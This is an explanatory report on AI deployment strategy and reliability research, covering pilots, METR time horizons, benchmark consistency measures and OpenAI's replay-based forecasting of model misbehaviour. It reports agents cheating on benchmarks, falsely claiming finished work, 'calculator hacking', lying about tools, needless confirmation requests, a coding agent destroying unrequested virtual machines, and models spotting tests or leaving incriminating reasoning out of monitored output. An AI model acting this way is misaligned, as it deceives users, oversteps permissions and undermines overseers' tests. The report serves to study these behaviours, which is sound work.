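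Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the pilot and then use the results to approve or reject full release, which doesn't require knowing what the developer believes. But they measure success by the regulator's own beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator following this rule would hold back a good system. In the paper's first version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) instead found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval wasn't enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The case for some kind of pilot is therefore stronger than the case for a particular way of enforcing it.

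They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so the regulator either approves or bans the system and a pilot has no value. This is too simple. In the airline example, what the airline learns from a pilot with 5% of customers can still protect the other 95%, even if the harm to the 5% is permanent.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its policy of learning from successive releases "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for the policy: to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to let people benefit. The argument that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" assumes that AI progresses continuously, so that developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

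OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) puts more emphasis on limits. During restricted internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The episode is good evidence for a small, closely watched stage before release, but much weaker evidence for early public release, because OpenAI found the failures without involving the public.

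Critics object to where the policy puts the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. Under such a rule, a developer that tested less would find fewer reasons to wait. Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The statement presents the company's initial decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, as a product of its older belief in sudden progress. OpenAI has since softened the wording. The version quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* described that approach as treating systems with "disproportionate" caution, while the current version uses "outsized".

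Another objection is that the people harmed by a system's early failures may not be the ones who benefit from the improvements that follow. A customer who loses a refund helps the developer improve the assistant for later customers, and a pedestrian hit by a driverless car never chose to take part. A developer can reduce this unfairness by telling pilot users about the risks and compensating them for failures, but money can't repair some harms.

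Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI accepts that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems", and that some future risks may be unacceptable despite the benefits. A more capable model can fail in new ways, and the same failure can do more damage if the model has more authority. If a fault in the airline's next assistant would cost $30 million a month instead of $5 million, immediate release would go from an expected gain of $7.2 million to an expected loss of $0.3 million. A 5% pilot certain to reveal the fault would still be worth $7.3 million. Greater capability is therefore a reason to start smaller, even if the previous release went well.

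### Competition and the time spent on testing

Competition can give a developer a strong reason to release early even when the public has almost nothing to gain. If the developer delays for a month and its customers move to an equally good rival, the customers lose little, but the developer may lose them for good. Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Guerreiro and colleagues model a race between AI developers, but both find that companies release too early even without one, because they don't bear all the harm.

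The most specific public evidence on testing time comes from a Financial Times report of April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. When a reporter later asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks.

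Developers can sometimes do as much testing in fewer days by automating tests and running many at once, but automation can't replace weeks of watching people use a system. The report concerned safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, so it provides little direct evidence about ordinary reliability. OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI at the time, but that doesn't prove that competition caused the cuts.

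In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Companies still hold back sometimes. OpenAI paused its long-task model that year, and Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April.

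### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that each fear losing customers by waiting could agree to wait together. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress in favour of safety. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that this was an illegal agreement between competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

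The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", and that competition allows for responsible progress. That argument is weakest where competition makes it costly for one company to wait. But companies that agree on a delay for safety could also use it to protect their profits, which is why such agreements are suspect under antitrust law.

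Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Huamani reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin.

A law requiring every developer to run a pilot wouldn't depend on an agreement between companies. The plaintiffs say they don't oppose companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

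## Benchmark tests of capability and reliability

Before a pilot starts, a developer can learn something about an AI system's reliability by giving it the same benchmark tasks several times and recording how often the result changes. Researchers who do this usually find a reliability gap, though its size varies greatly by model and type of task.

### One success or every success

"Pass@k" is the share of tasks a system completes at least once in k attempts, while "pass^k" is the share it completes in all k attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024.

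The two refund agents each get 90% of requests right, but they score differently on pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five succeed. The agent that always fails on foreign currencies scores 90% on both measures, however many attempts it gets. The agent that fails at random scores 99.999% on pass@5 and 59% on pass^5.

The right measure depends on whether someone can check the results before they take effect. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function, test each and keep one that works, so pass@5 is a fair guide. It is a poor guide for airline refunds, because the airline can't send five and then choose the correct one.

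Researchers usually estimate pass^k from more than k runs. In *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, the score for a task with c successes in n runs is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

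### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The broadest study of the gap between capability and reliability is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can issue refunds, change bookings and cancel flights. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

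Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team turned off deliberate randomness in its output, so any remaining differences came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks under harder conditions, for which they had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of the data the agent received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. For τ-bench, a language model also checked the records for broken rules.

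The study has twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The most important measure of consistency is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Suppose an agent succeeds on all five runs for six of ten tasks, on four runs for three tasks, and on none for the last task. Its accuracy is 84%, and its average outcome consistency is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.36 + 1) / 10 ≈ 0.81. The refund agent that always fails on foreign currencies would score 1. The refund agent that fails at random would average about 0.71 over five runs and approach 0.64 with more runs.

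Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. A company may care about both even when the answer is right, because an agent that takes different steps each time is harder to audit.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent gets 75% of tasks right in the original wording and 63% after paraphrasing, its robustness is 0.84.

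Predictability has two parts. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave more confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that gets 70% of tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time has good calibration but useless discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

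The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a rule violation and the average severity of violations, each of which is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, scores 0.97. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

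The final version of the study corrects the formula for outcome consistency used in the first preprint. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the results, the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five attempts scored no better than one with three. Four readers reported the mistake. The early summary by Rabanser and colleagues gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, while the dashboard, which also covers newer models, now lists 55% to 87%.

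The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA, because they could open a file that contained the answers, see the benchmark's name in file paths, and find copies of the answers online. The team blocked all three and repaired faults in its own software, including a missing component that had made the agent fail on every task with a certain kind of spreadsheet.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

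Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The team suggests that models may behave more consistently on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

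Accuracy and overall reliability scores aren't directly comparable. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but a reliability score of 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent works 87% of the time. An agent that completes one task in six can score 0.69 because it fails consistently and performs no worse with tool faults than under normal conditions. The trends within each part of reliability are therefore more useful than the overall score.

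Outcome consistency is still low enough to cause problems. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

Some of this may be arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency can therefore fall lowest in agents near 50% accuracy, while an agent that fails almost every task is necessarily consistent. The dashboard's scores fit this pattern. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, an agent with 50% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55, and the four agents with 75% to 80% accuracy score between 0.81 and 0.87.

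Princeton gives 13 of the 15 agents a score of at least 0.9 for handling tool faults, and 13 for handling format changes, but only six for handling paraphrased instructions. This is awkward for deployers, who can control their data formats more easily than their customers' wording.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 80% but a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so an airline couldn't safely let it decide which refunds to pass to a clerk. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI research agents, describes a related problem in a study of ten models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

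Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Results for newer models

The Princeton results include only models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but other teams have tested these and other recent models repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

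| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 20 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 12% |

The estimates in the last column are slightly high, because a task with 19 successes still adds to the score. GPT-5.2 completed 44 tasks on every attempt and 77 on none. It had mixed results on the other 386, about three quarters of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for success on all 20 attempts, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was close behind at 46.9%, although it came fifth on average success, at 58%. A company that chose by average success would have ranked it below less reliable models.

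*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on unfamiliar software, also shows a difference between completing a task once and completing it reliably. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47 tasks at least once but only 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra completed 36 at least once and 15 every time. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most on individual tasks, but its total score was the most stable of any model because its gains and losses on different tasks cancelled out. Anyone who compared only total scores across runs would have thought it very consistent.

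The gap between capability and reliability can be small for the best models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can complete long series of requests to other software, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Across 467 tasks, the leading models' average success rate was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks they completed on all five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was 26.3 points. Every model completed at least 85% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, so the ranking mostly reflected consistency. These results suggest that unreliability is not a fixed feature of language models, at least on structured tasks.

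*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) is less encouraging about robustness. It compares each task with a version that adds hazards to the agent's environment. The five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, which would give a robustness score of about 0.5 by Princeton's formula. Most of the loss came from tasks that the models could no longer complete in any of four attempts, so retrying wouldn't have helped much. The high scores for broken tools and reformatted data in the Princeton study may therefore reflect mild tests. The rankings also changed, with GPT-6 Astra fifth on the clean tasks and first on those with hazards.

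### Objections to the Princeton study

The most fundamental objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. Rabanser and colleagues set that threshold at 99.9% or higher, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They add that developers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve, so there will probably always be tasks on which accuracy is far from perfect. This reply is convincing for research on the newest tasks, but less so for an airline, whose refund requests don't get harder every year. An agent could become accurate enough to handle those requests long before it is accurate enough for every job.

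Neither Princeton benchmark included enough attempts to show 99.9% accuracy, which allows at most 1 failure in 1,000. Five runs of the 26 tasks on one benchmark make 130 attempts. Even if all were successful and independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate only below about 1 in 43. The 825 attempts on GAIA, under the same conditions, would put it below 1 in 275.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choice of measures is partly subjective. They fixed the list before running experiments so that the results couldn't influence it, but the weights are still a matter of judgement. Consistency, for example, is a poor goal for a brainstorming tool, and they say users can drop or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose.

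The evidence is also narrow, since the study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). A different scaffold might produce quite different results, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Turning off deliberate randomness may also have made agents look more consistent than they are in practice. The newer benchmarks partly address the narrow coverage by showing the gap on business and coding tasks too, but *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that the size of the gap in one setting does little to predict its size in another.

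Even if reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, it could still improve quickly. In the team's early summary, a straight line through their results reaches 100% reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They don't have data to prove this, and admit that "we just have to wait and see". If they are right and each such step took two years, an agent at 90% would need six years to reach 99.99%.

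### How errors add up over long tasks

An agent is less likely to complete a task that has more steps, just as a pilot deployment with more tasks is less likely to finish without a failure. The table gives the chance of completing the task, assuming that the steps are independent and that any error makes the task fail.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
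| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Improving an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Even an agent that completes a 100-step task only half the time makes an error on just one step in about 145.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. It has 136 families of four similar prompts, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on four attempts each. A model that was right 99% of the time would pass about 85% of families if its errors were independent. The leading models got almost every question right at least once, but they differed much more when they had to be right every time. On average, about half of the shortfall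 came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time. A developer could look for a specific cause of the consistent failures, but the intermittent ones would be harder to fix.

Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an early error can make later ones more likely, as when an agent reads the wrong customer's record and then carries out the remaining steps for the wrong person. The table therefore shows how quickly reliability can fall, but developers still have to measure performance on long tasks directly.

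### METR's task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a system starts to fail, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent takes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

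GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer who could identify the tasks in the successful third would have a reliable system for them, even though the average success rate across the whole group is about 50%.

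If an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant chance of failure would predict.

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons seemed to grow in 2026. METR's initial estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 for GPT-5. Commenters in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum discussion, found this strange because the two horizons had previously risen together, and one suggested that noise had inflated the 50% figure. In March, METR (2026) reported that failures on very easy tasks strongly affected its curve, tending to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves cut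 recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be about 9.4 and 2.1 hours, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The apparent growth in the gap is therefore weak evidence that reliability was falling behind.

Even the 50% horizon became hard to measure. After METR corrected an error in its method, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The benchmark had too few long tasks. It had 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

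Scoring rules can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs the work done, because a program that passes a test only through cheating still doesn't work.

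METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar. The horizons themselves would still be much shorter. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about ten minutes at 99%.

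Outside researchers have more confidence in the trend than in the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI models, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in success rate could therefore greatly change an 80% horizon such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

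*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, appeared on November 20 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

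Time horizons on real work may be much shorter than those on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison uses estimates from a general index of model capability instead of direct METR measurements. But METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

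## Forecasting failures before release by replaying real conversations

Models often do worse on real work than on benchmarks, so OpenAI has started testing new models on conversations that people have already had with older ones. It uses the new model's replies to forecast how often that model will misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method as Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested it on four GPT-5-series releases.

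### From old conversations to a forecast

The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes everything after one of the user's messages in each. The new model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of failure, and the team adds any important ones to its list. The team then finalizes the instructions for a grader, a language model that checks each reply for every failure on the list. The forecast rate for each kind of failure is the share of replies that the grader flags for it. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 for inventing a tool's output, the team expects 20 such failures per 100,000 turns after release.

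After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the model to see whether the audit missed a kind of failure, whether each known failure became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were. A score on deliberately difficult prompts can't be checked this way because it doesn't estimate how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

Replay resembles shadow running, but with stored requests instead of live ones. The new model writes only one reply, so the conversation has little chance to drift from a real one. But replay can't show how the user would have responded to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

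The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, employees, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

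For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 failures. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or poor work, including reliability failures such as claiming to have finished a task the model hadn't done. The team also made forecasts for the earlier releases, but only in hindsight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content, so the three model changes give 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

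Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the older method's six misses. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, so the scores couldn't indicate a change. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the older method in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release the team forecast without knowing the results.

OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a failure that happens 10 times in 100,000 turns, that would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but a developer can also do that with a much simpler forecast, by assuming that every failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model.

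For GPT-5.4, replay didn't beat that assumption overall. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 failures, and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for evidence that replay was better. The table shows some of replay's best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (the "no change" forecast) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
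|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures the grader found in N real replies. A lower score is better. The formula heavily penalises a forecast that is far too low for a common failure, so a few failures decided the result. Replay gained a lot from its forecast for lying about tools, which correctly showed the rate tripling. It lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking together.

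Replay's forecast was closer than the "no change" forecast for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. However, a developer doesn't know before release which group a failure belongs to.

Some of the error was constant, which makes it easier to correct. When the team replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, about a third below the real rate of 56.0. Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 for the same proportional shortfall raises it to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. OpenAI has since begun comparing one replay with another, so that errors of this kind mostly cancel out.

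The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The team registered its first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered a second set on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set beat neither the "no change" assumption (p = 0.64) nor Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The second set clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank after the team corrected mistakes in its data (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat the corrected result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

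### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it has searched the web. The user may then trust the answer because they think it came from a search. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misconduct that the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The audit found it when the team later replayed GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1. Replaying old conversations with a new model can therefore reveal a failure that the old model never produced. The result covers one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it is weak evidence that an audit would catch rarer or subtler ones.

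Replay then badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns when the real rate was 35.2. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose.

Such an error has two likely sources. People may ask the new model different things, or the replay may not work like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference must have come from the copy of the production environment. They then compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, which differed only in its requests.

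The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that its replay software generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem it has since fixed. Tools are harder to copy because a web search may return different pages a month later.

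For a typical failure, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions at the time, so the team can't attribute the variation to users alone. The team suggests using the most recent conversations, although its own forecasts drew on a longer period.

### Whether the model recognises a test

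A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case tests would underestimate its failure rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many tests were identifiable from exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that it misclassified came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

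A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones. In traditional tests, the share ranged from 0.8% on a set of questions about OpenAI's own research problems to 76% on tests designed to tempt the model into cheating. For chat, replay therefore seems to avoid prompting most of these thoughts.

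### Coding agents and simulated tools

Agents are much harder to replay than chatbots. In one task, a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times to read files, run programs and contact other services. Those files and services may have changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. The simulator could look at the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from outside services without changing anything.

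To test the simulation's realism, the team showed a judge model the real ending of each task and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. The team had spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so a new judge might make fewer mistakes. In OpenAI's later tests with newer models, the rate was about 42%.

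### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use replay before releasing models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report from July, forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much harmful content as GPT-5.5, except for prohibited sexual content, which was expected to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. The company also expected about 30% fewer false claims of finished work, and the replay showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI counted a change as significant if the probability of its arising by chance was less than 10%, and did not adjust for testing many failures at once. In 20 such comparisons, chance alone would produce about two "significant" changes.

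OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 to test its copy of the production environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misconduct, so the copy appears to have improved. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its method too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its forecasting method needs to keep a copy of the old one so that it can check its earlier forecasts.

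The forecast for coding agents has better support. Replay suggested that Sol would take severe actions (ones a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to) more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user let Sol delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI judged that such behaviour was still rare, released the model and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

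For its next major model, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the grader flagged 73 severe actions by Sol and 34 by Astra. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons to doubt it.

Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, done by several models. Newer agents may therefore recognize replay as a test more often than GPT-5.2 did in chat. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This is some evidence that suspicion of a test doesn't fully explain the difference, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

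The other problem is that the grader relies on the model's written reasoning to detect misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the replay as evidence that Astra is better behaved, but also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because the grader missed more misconduct.

### Replaying public conversations

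Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts, because the company can't share its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

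Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would have less of a given failure, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for roughly ranking risks, but not accurate enough to decide a close choice between two models.

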